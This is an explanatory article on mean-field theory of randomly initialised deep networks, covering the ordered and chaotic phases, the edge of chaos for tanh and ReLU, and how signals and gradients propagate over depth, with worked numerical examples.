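# Ordered and chaotic phases in randomly initialised deep networks

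## Random networks, weight variance and the discovery of the two phases

A deep neural network is a function made of many simple layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the function's constants, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The constants' starting values are usually drawn at random, so an untrained network is a random function, and its behaviour depends heavily on how widely those values are spread. When the spread is small, the network is in the ordered phase, and if it is deep enough it gives almost the same output for every input. A large spread puts it in the chaotic phase, where two nearly identical inputs produce unrelated outputs. The boundary between the phases is called the edge of chaos. Caesar (2026) states in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* that deep networks train best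 when they start on this boundary. For very wide networks, theorists can calculate exactly where it lies.

### Layers, activation functions and training

The plainest deep network is the fully connected one. Each of its hidden layers holds N neurons (N is the width), and there are L layers (L is the depth). Every neuron receives the outputs x_1, …, x_N of all the neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias:

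z_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_iN x_N + b_i

This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, z_i. The neuron applies a fixed activation function, φ, to it and passes the result, φ(z_i), to the next layer. φ must be curved because if it were a straight line through the origin, a network of any depth would reduce to a single layer.

Most of the theory concerns two activation functions. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is S-shaped. Near zero it is close to the line φ(z) = z, and further out it flattens towards −1 and +1, where the neuron is said to saturate. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU has no upper bound, which makes its phase diagram rather different from that of tanh. The early work on the two phases mostly concerned tanh.

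Training a network requires a loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs miss their targets. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight and bias. Gradient descent moves each weight and bias a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the output. At each layer it multiplies by the slopes of the activation function and by the same weights that carried the signal upwards, so the gradient at the bottom of a 100-layer network contains a hundred successive factors. If the typical factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003 and the weights in the lowest layers hardly change, whereas a typical factor of 1.1 gives a product of nearly 14,000 and the first training step changes the weights far too much.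 These two problems, called vanishing and exploding gradients, made deep networks hard to train for many years.

The weights are drawn at random so that neurons in the same layer can learn different features. If the neurons all started with identical weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same gradient and stay identical throughout training. We still have to choose how large the random weights should be.

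### The scale of the weights

A neuron's pre-activation is the sum of N random terms, one for each input, plus a bias. When the weights are independent and have mean zero, the variances of the terms add, so the variance of their sum is N times the variance of a single weight times the mean square of the incoming activations. To keep the pre-activations the same size at any width, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) gave each weight a variance of σ_w²/N in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. From here on, "weight variance" means σ_w². The bias variance, σ_b², is not divided by N because each neuron has only one bias.

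In a layer with N = 300 and σ_w² = 1.5, each weight has variance 1.5/300 = 0.005, or a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the incoming activations have a mean square of 0.3, the pre-activations have variance 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 and a typical size of 0.67, where tanh is still fairly steep. If each weight were instead drawn with variance 1.5, without dividing by N, the typical pre-activation would be about 12, where tanh is so flat that almost no gradient would get through.

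Some papers quote σ_w and others σ_w², which causes mistakes. Poole and colleagues label their plots with σ_w and σ_b, while *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) uses σ_w² and σ_b². A value of 2 on a σ_w axis is a weight variance of 4, and a σ_b of 0.3 is a bias variance of 0.09. Older papers instead use a gain, a number that multiplies all the weights and plays the role of σ_w. Software often takes the standard deviation of a single weight, which is 0.07 in the example above.

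### Two inputs on their way through the layers

Suppose two photographs of the same handwritten digit differ in a few pixels. We can pass both through one random network with fixed weights and biases and track the difference between their pre-activations.

In every layer the activation function first shrinks the difference. If a neuron's pre-activation is 0.5 for one photograph and 0.6 for the other, tanh turns these into 0.462 and 0.537, and a gap of 0.1 becomes 0.075. The gap shrinks much more when the pre-activations are larger in magnitude. For example, 2.0 and 2.1 become 0.964 and 0.970, a gap of about 0.006. The weights then multiply the squared difference by σ_w², on average over the neurons. The biases are the same for both photographs and cancel in the difference, but large biases still affect it by pushing the pre-activations out to where tanh is flat. The stretch factor, χ₁, is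 the net factor by which one layer multiplies a small squared distance.

If χ₁ is 0.8, the squared distance falls to 11 per cent of its initial value after ten layers and to about one part in 70,000 after fifty. Inputs that start far apart also converge, so deep in the network a photograph of a 3 and a photograph of a 7 produce practically the same pre-activations. This is the ordered phase. In the extreme case, all the weights are zero, so each pre-activation is just a bias and the input has no effect.

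If χ₁ is instead 1.25 and the two photographs start with a squared distance of 0.001, that distance grows to 0.009 after ten layers. At that rate it would reach 0.8 after thirty layers, but by then it is comparable with the size of the signals themselves, and since tanh never exceeds 1, the growth has to level off. This is the chaotic phase. The correlation between the two inputs (the cosine similarity of their pre-activations, which is 1 when they point the same way) settles at a value below 1, the same value whether the pair began as near-duplicates or as pictures of different things. A chaotic network therefore loses the information about which inputs were similar, as an ordered network does, but it does so by making every pair equally dissimilar rather than making every pair alike.

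At χ₁ = 1 a small distance stays as it is from layer to layer. Those settings form the edge of chaos.

The word "chaos" comes from the study of systems that evolve in time, where it refers to the long-run growth of small disturbances. Poole and colleagues speak of "transient chaos" in feedforward networks because signals there travel only from each layer to the next and stop after L layers. Once the weights are set, the network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

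### Why wide networks behave predictably

A phase transition is a drastic change in the large-scale properties of a system as some external setting varies, as when ice melts. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (Kadmon, 2024) describes the usual sign of one as an order parameter, a large-scale quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. In a random deep network, the settings are σ_w² and σ_b², and the order parameter can be 1 minus the final correlation. For a tanh network with some bias, this is exactly zero throughout the ordered phase and starts to rise as soon as the weight variance crosses the boundary.

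Such a transition is sharp only in a large system, where size means the number of molecules for water and the width N for a network. The mean square of a layer's pre-activations, or the mean squared distance between two inputs, is an average over N neurons, which are independent draws from one distribution given the layer below. Such averages fluctuate by a relative amount of order N^(−1/2), as Caesar notes, which is roughly 6 per cent at a width of 300 and 3 per cent at 1,000. As the width grows, the fluctuations disappear, and two networks with different random weights but the same two variances give the same averages for a given pair of inputs, even though no neuron in one corresponds to any neuron in the other. Poole and colleagues call this "emergent determinism".

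Width also simplifies the analysis in a second way. Each pre-activation is a sum of many small independent terms, so it follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and one can replace the average over neurons with an average over a Gaussian variable. The resulting description, called mean-field theory, uses a couple of numbers per layer instead of hundreds of thousands of random weights. Poole and colleagues checked it against simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons in each layer, and individual networks followed the predicted curves closely. The agreement is poorer in narrow networks, particularly deep ones, because fluctuations add up from layer to layer.

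### From recurrent networks to deep ones

The transition was first found in models of the brain. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied a recurrent network of N nonlinear units with random connections. In a recurrent network, neurons feed back into each other, so the state at one moment drives the state at the next. A mean-field theory, exact for large N, predicted that activity would stay steady below a critical gain and become chaotic above it. Kadmon explains that this answered an old puzzle in neuroscience by showing that neurons that respond regularly in isolation can fire irregularly in a network without any source of noise, because the connections are disordered. Running a recurrent network for L time steps closely resembles passing a signal through a deep network with L layers, except that the recurrent network reuses the same weights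 at every step instead of having a new random set in each layer.

Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger then asked how the edge of chaos might be useful. In *Real-time computation at the edge of chaos in recurrent neural networks* (2004), they calculated the critical boundary for random networks of threshold gates, units with only two possible outputs. A related paper by Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein, *At the Edge of Chaos*, used a test for chaos based on work by Derrida and Pomeau, in which two copies of a network start in slightly different states and receive the same input, and the number of units that differ is tracked over time. Raising the variance of the weights consistently led to chaos. The three then kept the random network fixed and trained only a linear classifier to read its state, on tasks such as reporting the parity of three input bits from some steps earlier.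 Performance peaked near the critical line. On the chaotic side, the state still depended on how the network had started, which made the recent input hard to read off. The result concerns memory for a stream of inputs, so it was only suggestive for deep networks, where gradient descent changes all the weights.

Meanwhile, people who trained deep networks were approaching the same boundary for practical reasons. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They pointed out that a common recipe of the time, drawing weights uniformly between −1/√N and 1/√N, gives a weight variance σ_w² of only 1/3. If tanh is treated as linear, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by σ_w², so five layers reduce it by a factor of 243, and the gradient shrinks in the same way as it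 propagates backward. They proposed a weight variance of 1, with a compromise for layers of unequal width.

ReLU needs a different weight variance because it sets about half of the pre-activations to zero, which halves the mean square. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) therefore doubled the variance to 2, which *Dropout Universality* (2026) identifies as the edge-of-chaos value for ReLU. In the 2015 paper's experiments on image recognition, a 22-layer network trained under either rule, but a 30-layer network trained only under the new rule and stalled completely under the old one. The missing factor of 2 per layer is easy to overlook in a shallow network but compounds to about a billion over 30 layers.

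Both rules came from following the size of one signal, or of one gradient. Neither derivation looked at a pair of inputs.

### Who found what in 2016

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) partly anticipated the discovery of the two phases in deep feedforward networks. Their paper, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, is mostly about networks without activation functions, but a part near the end covers deep tanh networks with no biases and with orthogonal weights (random rotations, which preserve length). They found a phase transition at a gain of 1. Below it the signal dies away with depth, and above it the signal persists however deep the network is. They called the critical gain the edge of chaos, and in simulations of 100 layers they saw that small changes to the input came through best near it. However, their theory tracked only the size of a single signal, and without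 biases they could vary only the gain, whereas later work varies both the weight variance and the bias variance.

In June 2016, Poole and colleagues discovered the transition between order and chaos as the field now understands it. They studied random networks to find out whether the very complicated functions that deep networks can compute are rare or typical of the whole class. For Gaussian weights and biases, they derived how the size of one signal and the correlation between two signals change from layer to layer, and showed that the line χ₁ = 1 divides the plane of weight and bias settings into an ordered and a chaotic phase. They did not test at which settings gradient descent could train a network.

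Schoenholz and colleagues took that step in November 2016. They credited the transition and the mean-field method to Poole and colleagues. Their own work calculated how many layers a signal can cross before its information fades, a depth that grows without limit as the settings approach the boundary. They also showed that gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. They proposed that a network is trainable only if information can cross its whole depth, and tested this by training networks of up to 300 layers on two standard image datasets. They acknowledged that others had already recommended starting near the edge of chaos; their new contribution was to predict how deep a network can be when it starts some way from that edge. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Surya Ganguli co-wrote both 2016 papers, and Ganguli also co-wrote the 2013 paper.

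## Working out which phase a network is in

The activation function, weight variance and bias variance determine the phase of a very wide network, so finding it requires no data. The first step is to find the steady signal size, q*. The next is to work out how a further layer changes the correlation between two inputs of that size, which gives the stretch factor, χ₁, and therefore the phase. The example throughout is a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05, which Schoenholz and colleagues used in their training runs.

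### The variance map

Take one input and one layer, and treat the activations φ(z_j) of the layer below as fixed numbers. Each pre-activation in the next layer is the sum of the terms W_ij φ(z_j) plus a bias b_i. If the weights and biases are Gaussian, this is a sum of independent Gaussian terms with mean zero, so it is Gaussian with mean zero too. Its variance is the sum of the variances of its terms, and since each weight has variance σ_w²/N, this comes to

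σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j φ(z_j)² + σ_b²

As Caesar notes, this formula is exact at any width. The neurons in the new layer are also exactly independent at any width, since each has its own weights and bias.

Infinite width comes in at the next step. The pre-activations z_j in the layer below are themselves N independent draws from a Gaussian, whose variance is that layer's signal size, q. As N grows, the average of φ(z_j)² over the neurons approaches its expected value. Write z, without an index, for a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and E for the average over it. Then √q z has variance q, and the signal size of the next layer is

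q_next = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b²

This is the variance map, which applies from the second hidden layer onwards. In the first layer, no activation function has acted on the input yet, so the signal size is σ_w² times the mean square of the input's components, plus σ_b².

The average E is an integral over the bell curve. For tanh one evaluates it numerically, which is easy because the integrand is smooth. In this example, averaging over 21 equally spaced values of z between −5 and 5, weighted by the height of the curve, gives three correct figures. Some activation functions, such as sine, need no numerical integration. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) gives a closed form for sine, which for a single input reduces to q_next = σ_w² (1 − e^(−2q))/2 + σ_b².

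### Iterating to the steady signal size

If the weight variance is 1.5, the bias variance is 0.05 and the signal size in some layer is 0.8, then the average of tanh² is 0.354 and the next layer has a signal size of 1.5 × 0.354 + 0.05 = 0.58. The layers after that have 0.50, 0.46, 0.44, 0.43 and 0.42, where the sequence settles. A signal that starts at 0.1 grows to the same value, which is the fixed point of the map, q* = 0.42. With the same bias variance, q* is 0.19 at a weight variance of 1.0, 0.57 at 1.76 and 1.43 at 3.0.

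A steady value must exist for tanh because tanh² never exceeds 1, which keeps q_next between σ_b² and σ_w² + σ_b². Combette and colleagues consider a class of bounded activation functions, including tanh and sine, for which the average of φ² grows with q but less than proportionally. The ratio q_next/q therefore falls as q rises, so it can equal 1, as a steady value requires, at no more than one positive q. Smaller signals grow towards that value and larger ones shrink towards it.

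Poole and colleagues had stated the result more broadly, but Wolinski and Arbel (2022) refuted the broader claim in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* by constructing an activation function with infinitely many stable signal sizes. With such a function, q* depends on the size of the input, so one network could be in different phases for different inputs. Tanh does not have this problem, but ReLU has a different one, because every signal size is steady at its critical weight variance.

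### The correlation map

Two inputs pass through the same weights and biases. Let z_j and z̃_j be their pre-activations at neuron j. The same calculation as before, with a product in place of the square, gives the covariance of their pre-activations in the next layer:

σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j φ(z_j) φ(z̃_j) + σ_b²

This is again exact at any width. The bias variance enters in full because both inputs receive the same bias at every neuron.

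Infinite width now replaces the average over neurons with an average over a pair of correlated Gaussian variables, u and v. If both signals have already settled at q*, then u and v both have variance q*, and their correlation is the correlation c of the two inputs at the current layer. One can build such a pair from two independent standard Gaussians, z and y:

u = √q* z,  v = √q* (c z + √(1 − c²) y)

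Dividing the covariance by q* turns it into a correlation, which gives the correlation map:

c_next = (σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σ_b²) / q*

Setting both signal sizes to q* from the start is a simplification, because real inputs may begin at different sizes and their correlation changes while the sizes settle. In *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) justified it by proving that the true layer-to-layer map approaches the simplified one as depth increases, uniformly over all correlations from 0 to 1, for every activation function in practical use. The first few layers therefore affect the correlation a pair has when it enters the deeper layers, but not the rule it follows there.

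The value c = 1 is always a fixed point, because two identical inputs to a deterministic network remain identical. In the equations, v equals u when c = 1, so the numerator becomes σ_w² E[φ(u)²] + σ_b². This is the variance map evaluated at q*, which returns q*, so c_next = q*/q* = 1. The phase depends on whether two almost identical inputs become more alike or less alike.

### Why biases pull inputs together

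A small rearrangement shows the forces at work. Let r(c) be the correlation between the activations φ(u) and φ(v), that is, E[φ(u)φ(v)] divided by E[φ(u)²]. Let β = σ_b²/q* be the fraction of the steady signal that comes from the biases. The correlation map then reads

c_next = (1 − β) r(c) + β

The new correlation is a weighted average of r(c) and 1. The biases supply the 1 because they add the same numbers to both signals. The tanh activation function lowers the correlation, since r(c) is less than c whenever c lies between 0 and 1. In a wide layer without biases or an activation function, random weights leave the correlation unchanged. But a larger weight variance raises q*, which pushes the pre-activations further into the curved part of tanh and reduces β. Poole and colleagues describe these opposing effects as weights and nonlinearities competing with biases.

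In the example network, a pair with correlation 0.6 becomes more alike after one layer if the weight variance is 1.5, and less alike if it is 3.0. At 1.5, tanh lowers the correlation to 0.588, but the biases, which make up 12 per cent of the signal, raise it to 0.637. At 3.0, tanh lowers the correlation further, to 0.561, and the biases make up only 3.5 per cent of the signal, so they raise it only to 0.577. These changes accumulate over many layers. At 1.5, the correlation reaches 0.83 after ten layers and 0.92 after twenty, and eventually converges to 1. At 3.0, it falls to 0.42 after ten layers and 0.34 after twenty, and eventually converges to 0.30.

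### The slope at c = 1

The slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is enough to determine where the map leads without iterating it, and this slope has a simple formula.

To find the slope, differentiate E[φ(u)φ(v)] with respect to c. Only v depends on c, and its derivative is √q* (z − c y/√(1 − c²)), so the result is

√q* E[φ(u) φ′(v) (z − c y/√(1 − c²))]

For a standard Gaussian, integration by parts gives E[z F(z)] = E[F′(z)] for any well-behaved function F. Applied to the term with z, this yields

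√q* E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] + c √q* E[φ(u)φ″(v)]

because both u and v contain z. The term with y yields c √q* E[φ(u)φ″(v)], since only v contains y and the factor √(1 − c²) cancels. Subtracting one from the other removes the second derivatives and leaves q* E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] in all. The correlation map multiplies this by σ_w² and divides it by q*, so its slope is σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]. At c = 1 the variables u and v coincide, and the slope becomes

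χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

The stretch factor χ₁ is the slope of the correlation map at c = 1. The squared distance between two settled signals, per neuron, is 2q*(1 − c), so when c is near 1, one layer multiplies this distance by about χ₁. The bias variance affects χ₁ only through q*.

The slope χ₁ at c = 1 determines the limit that every positively correlated pair approaches, because the graph of c_next against c bends upwards between 0 and 1. If χ₁ is 1 or less, the graph lies above the diagonal c_next = c for all c from 0 up to 1, and the correlation of every such pair rises towards 1. If χ₁ exceeds 1, the graph is below the diagonal just to the left of c = 1, so nearly identical inputs become less correlated. But at c = 0 the tanh map returns σ_b²/q*, which is above the diagonal if there is any bias. The graph therefore crosses the diagonal exactly once between 0 and 1, at the final correlation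 c*, and pairs approach c* from both sides. Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021) plot the same change in *Activation function design for deep networks* for a version of tanh made of straight segments, where a stable fixed point below 1 appears once the weight variance is large enough.

For the example network, with a bias variance of 0.05, numerical integration gives:

| Weight variance σ_w² | Steady signal size q* | Stretch factor χ₁ | Phase | Final correlation c* |
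|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.76 | ordered | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.94 | ordered | 1 |
| 1.76 | 0.57 | 1.00 | edge of chaos | 1 |
| 3.0 | 1.43 | 1.21 | chaotic | 0.30 |

As the weights grow, more neurons saturate, and the average squared slope of tanh falls from 0.76 in the first row to 0.40 in the last. But σ_w² triples, so the product of the two, in the third column, still rises. On the edge of chaos the correlation also converges to 1, but much more slowly than in the ordered phase.

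### The tanh phase diagram

Repeating the calculation over a grid of weight and bias variances produces the phase diagram. There is a quicker way to draw the boundary. Choose a steady signal size q* and solve the two conditions, χ₁ = 1 and q_next = q*, for the two variances. As Caesar shows, this gives

σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′(√q* z)²],  σ_b² = q* − E[φ(√q* z)²] / E[φ′(√q* z)²]

Increasing q* from zero traces the whole line. If the bias variance is given instead, Hayou and colleagues start from q = 0 and repeatedly replace q with σ_b² + E[φ²]/E[φ′²] until it converges. The critical weight variance is then 1/E[φ′²]. They also proved that for tanh and similar functions, this procedure finds a critical weight variance at every bias variance.

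With weight variance on the horizontal axis and bias variance on the vertical one, the boundary starts at (1, 0) and runs upwards to the right. At first it stays very close to the horizontal axis. A bias variance of 0.002 raises the critical weight variance from 1 to 1.24, and a bias variance of 0.05 raises it to 1.76. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) gives a critical σ_w of 1.396 for σ_b = 0.3, which is a weight variance of 1.95 at a bias variance of 0.09. The ordered phase lies above and to the left of the boundary, and the chaotic phase lies below and to the right. Increasing the bias variance alone can therefore move a network with a weight variance above 1 from chaos to order. For instance, a tanh network with a weight variance of 1.5 is chaotic without biases and ordered with a bias variance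 of 0.05.

The horizontal axis, where there are no biases, behaves differently from the rest of the diagram. Zero is always a fixed point of the variance map there, because tanh(0) = 0. For very small signals tanh is nearly the identity, so each layer multiplies the signal size by about σ_w². When σ_w² is below 1, every signal shrinks to zero, so q* = 0. The stretch factor equals σ_w², so distances shrink too, and the network is ordered by the χ₁ test. Yet the correlation need not approach 1, because the distance between two signals shrinks at the same rate as the signals. Combette and colleagues treat this part of the axis as a third phase, the "vanishing variance phase", and show that the final correlation can still depend on the two inputs. This is hard to exploit in practice because both signals soon become too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

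Above a weight variance of 1, signals near zero grow instead, q* becomes positive and the network is chaotic. Unlike a network with some bias, it has no ordered phase in which q* is positive. The chaos is very weak just above the transition, where Caesar finds that ln χ₁ is approximately (σ_w² − 1)²/3. At a weight variance of 1.1, a small squared distance between two signals therefore takes about 300 layers to grow by a factor of e. Because there are no biases to keep them correlated, pairs of signals that start with a positive correlation end at c* = 0, which means they become orthogonal.

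With non-zero bias, the final correlation c* goes through three regimes as the weight variance increases. Up to the boundary, c* is 1. Beyond it, c* falls continuously, and Tamai and colleagues show that 1 − c* is at first proportional to the distance from the critical σ_w. For very large weights, Poole and colleagues describe a regime in which the biases no longer matter and c* is 0, though strictly c* only approaches 0. It cannot reach 0 because the tanh map sends a correlation of 0 to σ_b²/q*, which is positive for any non-zero bias. In the example network at a weight variance of 3.0, two orthogonal signals have a correlation of 0.035 one layer later.

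### Comparison with simulated networks

Poole and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, σ_b = 0.3 and several values of σ_w. Signal sizes reached the predicted q* from different starting values, often within four layers. Correlations typically took about 20 layers to get close to their final value. They also tested inputs that formed a circle. The correlation between points on the circle changed with depth as predicted for every angle between them, with some scatter within each network.

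Correlations settle more slowly than signal sizes because the correlation map lies closer to the diagonal, so each layer changes them less. In the example network with a weight variance of 1.5, each layer multiplies a small deviation of the signal size from q* by 0.55 and a small deviation of the correlation from 1 by χ₁ = 0.94. This difference also supports the shortcut in the correlation map, since the signal sizes settle long before the correlation does.

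The maps remain useful in networks much narrower than 1,000 neurons. Tamai and colleagues measured the growth rate of small differences in tanh networks of various widths and found that it was close to the infinite-width value at 50 neurons. In the narrowest networks they tried, small differences shrank at every weight variance in the range, so there was no chaotic phase. Near the boundary between phases, even a modest correction for finite width can change which phase a network is in.

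Wolinski and Arbel object, more basically, that pre-activations in networks of finite width are mostly not Gaussian. Both theory and their own experiments with images show tails that grow heavier with depth. This is consistent with the derivation above, in which each pre-activation is exactly Gaussian, because the two statements concern different distributions. With Gaussian weights, a pre-activation is Gaussian once the layer below is fixed, but its variance depends on that layer and, at finite width, differs from one random network to the next. Pooling many networks therefore mixes narrow and wide Gaussians, which produces heavy tails. As network width increases, the variances differ less and the tails become lighter. If the weights come from another distribution with the same variance, such as a uniform one, a pre-activation is only approximately Gaussian even with the layer below fixed,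 but the infinite-width maps and the phase boundary stay the same.

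## Calculating how far signals and gradients travel

Two networks in the same phase can behave differently at a given depth. The example networks with weight variances of 1.0 and 1.5 are both ordered, but when two inputs start with a correlation of 0.6, their correlation after twenty layers is above 0.99 in the first network and only 0.92 in the second. To predict such differences, Schoenholz and colleagues calculated how fast the variance map and the correlation map approach their fixed points. Near a fixed point each map is almost a straight line, so every layer multiplies the remaining deviation by the slope of that line. If the slope is between 0 and 1, the deviation decays exponentially, and one can express the speed of the decay as a number of layers.

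### The depth scale of the signal size

Suppose the signal size is q* + ε, where ε is small. The square root of q* + ε is about √q* + ε/(2√q*), so φ(√q z)² changes by ε z φφ′/√q*, where φ and φ′ are both evaluated at √q* z. The variance map averages this change and multiplies it by σ_w²:

ε_next = ε σ_w² E[z φφ′] / √q*

The same integration by parts as in the derivation of χ₁ turns E[z φφ′] into √q* E[φ′² + φφ″]. The first of these two terms gives the stretch factor, so

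ε_next = ε (χ₁ + σ_w² E[φφ″])

The bracket is the slope of the variance map at q*. After ℓ layers the deviation has shrunk by the ℓ-th power of this slope, which equals e^(−ℓ/ξ_q) if we define

ξ_q = −1 / ln(χ₁ + σ_w² E[φφ″])

The depth scale ξ_q is the number of layers over which a deviation in signal size shrinks by a factor of e. At a weight variance of 1.5, the slope of 0.55 gives a ξ_q of 1.7 layers, so ten layers shrink a small deviation by a factor of about 400.

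For tanh, ξ_q is short because the second term in the bracket is always negative. Tanh bends downwards where it is positive and upwards where it is negative, so φφ″ is never above zero. On the edge of chaos χ₁ is 1, and in the example the second term is −0.48, which gives a slope of 0.52 and a ξ_q of 1.5 layers. The signal size therefore settles quickly even where correlations hardly change.

There are two exceptions. The first is the end of the boundary near a weight variance of 1 and no bias, where q* is small and tanh is nearly straight. Caesar shows that the slope of the variance map there is about 1 − 2q*, so at q* = 0.05 the gap between the signal size and q* takes roughly ten layers to shrink by a factor of e. The second is ReLU, which has no curvature except at its kink, so the second term vanishes and the slope of the variance map is χ₁. *Dropout Universality* points out that ξ_q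 then grows without limit at the boundary along with the correlation depth, as long as a finite q* exists.

### The correlation depth

The slope of the correlation map at any correlation c is σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], as the derivation of χ₁ showed. What matters at great depth is the slope at the final correlation, c*. If u and v have variance q* and correlation c*, the difference between the current correlation and c* decays as e^(−ℓ/ξ_c), with

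ξ_c = −1 / ln(σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)])

In the ordered phase c* is 1, so u equals v, the slope is χ₁ and ξ_c is −1/ln χ₁. For the example network, this gives 3.6 layers at a weight variance of 1.0 and 16 layers at 1.5. As χ₁ approaches 1, ξ_c grows without limit. It is about 100 layers at χ₁ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999. At χ₁ = 1 the linear term no longer shrinks the difference, but the curvature of the map still does, more slowly than exponentially.

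Schoenholz and colleagues tested both formulas by iterating the maps from a signal size of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, for weight variances from 0.1 to 3.0 and bias variances from 0.01 to 0.3. The deviations fell exponentially over many orders of magnitude, and the fitted depth scales agreed well with the predicted ones, including the divergence of ξ_c at the boundary. Because they iterated the infinite-width equations, the test supports the straight-line approximation but doesn't show how well the equations describe a network of finite width.

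### The gradient recursion

Let δ_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation z_i. A neuron j affects the loss only through the neurons above it, so the chain rule gives

δ_j = φ′(z_j) Σ_i W_ij δ_i

where the sum runs over the N neurons i of the next layer. Write g for the mean of δ² over the neurons of a layer. When we square the sum and average over the weights, the cross terms vanish because different weights are independent with mean zero. The N remaining terms each contribute σ_w²/N times the mean squared gradient of the layer above, so the sum contributes σ_w² g_above. Multiplying by the average of φ′² gives

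g = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²] g_above = χ₁ g_above

In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by the stretch factor. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is δ_i times the activation that the weight multiplies. Since the size of the activations settles within a few layers, the squared weight gradients follow the same exponential curve as g.

If the layers differ in width, g also includes a factor equal to the width of the layer above divided by the width of the current layer. This factor cancels if one sums δ² over the neurons instead of averaging it.

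### The assumption of independent weights

The averaging step treated W_ij and δ_i as independent, but δ_i depends on the pre-activation z_i, which W_ij helps to determine. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore assumed that the weights in the backward pass are drawn independently of those in the forward pass. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) describes this as replacing each transposed weight matrix in backpropagation with a fresh random copy.

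No real network satisfies this assumption, so it needs a justification. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proved that the assumption can be used to calculate particular averages in networks whose width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, provided that the gradients at the output have mean zero. The proof did not cover batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales activations using the other inputs in a batch, although simulations agreed with the assumption there too. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), for example, uses the theorem to calculate the covariance of gradients.

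Caesar later avoided the assumption. Multiplying a small change in one layer by a matrix, the Jacobian, gives the resulting change in a much later layer, and backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transpose of the same matrix. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so they stretch random vectors by factors with the same distribution. At any width, the squared length of a gradient that starts in a random direction therefore grows or shrinks exactly as the squared distance between two nearby inputs does. A real loss does not produce a random direction independent of the network, so Caesar tested whether this matters by backpropagating both a random vector and the gradient of a classification loss through 2,000 tanh networks, each with 400 layers of 64 neurons. The two shrank at the same rate within the measurement error.

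This symmetry explains why gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. A small change to a weight in an early layer slightly changes that layer's pre-activations. In an ordered network, the original and changed signals converge as they pass through later layers, so the output barely changes and the derivative is tiny. In a chaotic network they separate, so the same small change has a large effect on the output.

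### Two depth scales in the chaotic phase

The squared gradient changes by a factor of e every 1/|ln χ₁| layers. This length equals ξ_c in the ordered phase but not in the chaotic phase, where the two come from slopes at different points of the correlation map. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, so it always depends on the slope at c = 1, where the two signals coincide. The correlation between two distinct inputs converges to c*, which is below 1 in the chaotic phase, at a rate set by the slope there. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, write χ₁ for the slope at c = 1 and χ_c* for the slope at c*.

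At a weight variance of 3.0 the slope is 1.21 at c = 1 and 0.89 at c* = 0.30. Squared gradients therefore grow by a factor of e about every 5 layers, while differences in correlation take 9 layers to shrink by the same factor. Just inside the chaotic phase the scales are almost equal. Caesar's expansion of the correlation map for nearly identical inputs is

1 − c_next = χ₁ (1 − c) − κ (1 − c)²

where κ measures the curvature of the map. It has a fixed point at 1 − c* = (χ₁ − 1)/κ, and the slope there is 2 − χ₁. If χ₁ is 1.01, for instance, the slope at c* is about 0.99, and both scales are close to 100 layers. For very large weights they separate completely. Tanh then acts like a switch between −1 and +1, the slope at c* tends to 2/π and ξ_c to 2.2 layers, while χ₁ grows without limit and the gradient scale shrinks to zero.

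The correlation depth also matters in the backward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the covariance between the gradients of two different inputs is multiplied at each layer by the slope at c*, so it decays over ξ_c layers in both phases. In the chaotic example, each gradient's mean square grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer while the covariance shrinks by a factor of 0.89. Their ratio, which is the correlation between the two gradients, therefore falls by a factor of 0.74 per layer and reaches 5 per cent of its initial value after ten layers. The lower layers of a deep chaotic network thus receive very large gradients that are almost unrelated from one training example to the next. In the ordered phase, the covariance and the mean square shrink at the same rate, so the gradients stay aligned as they vanish.

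### The example over 100 layers

With a bias variance of 0.05, the depth scales (in layers) and the effect of 100 layers on the squared gradient are:

| Weight variance σ_w² | ξ_q | ξ_c | Gradient scale | Squared gradient after 100 layers back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.6, vanishing | about 10⁻¹² |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 16 | 16, vanishing | about 0.002 |
| 1.76 | 1.5 | infinite | infinite | 1 |
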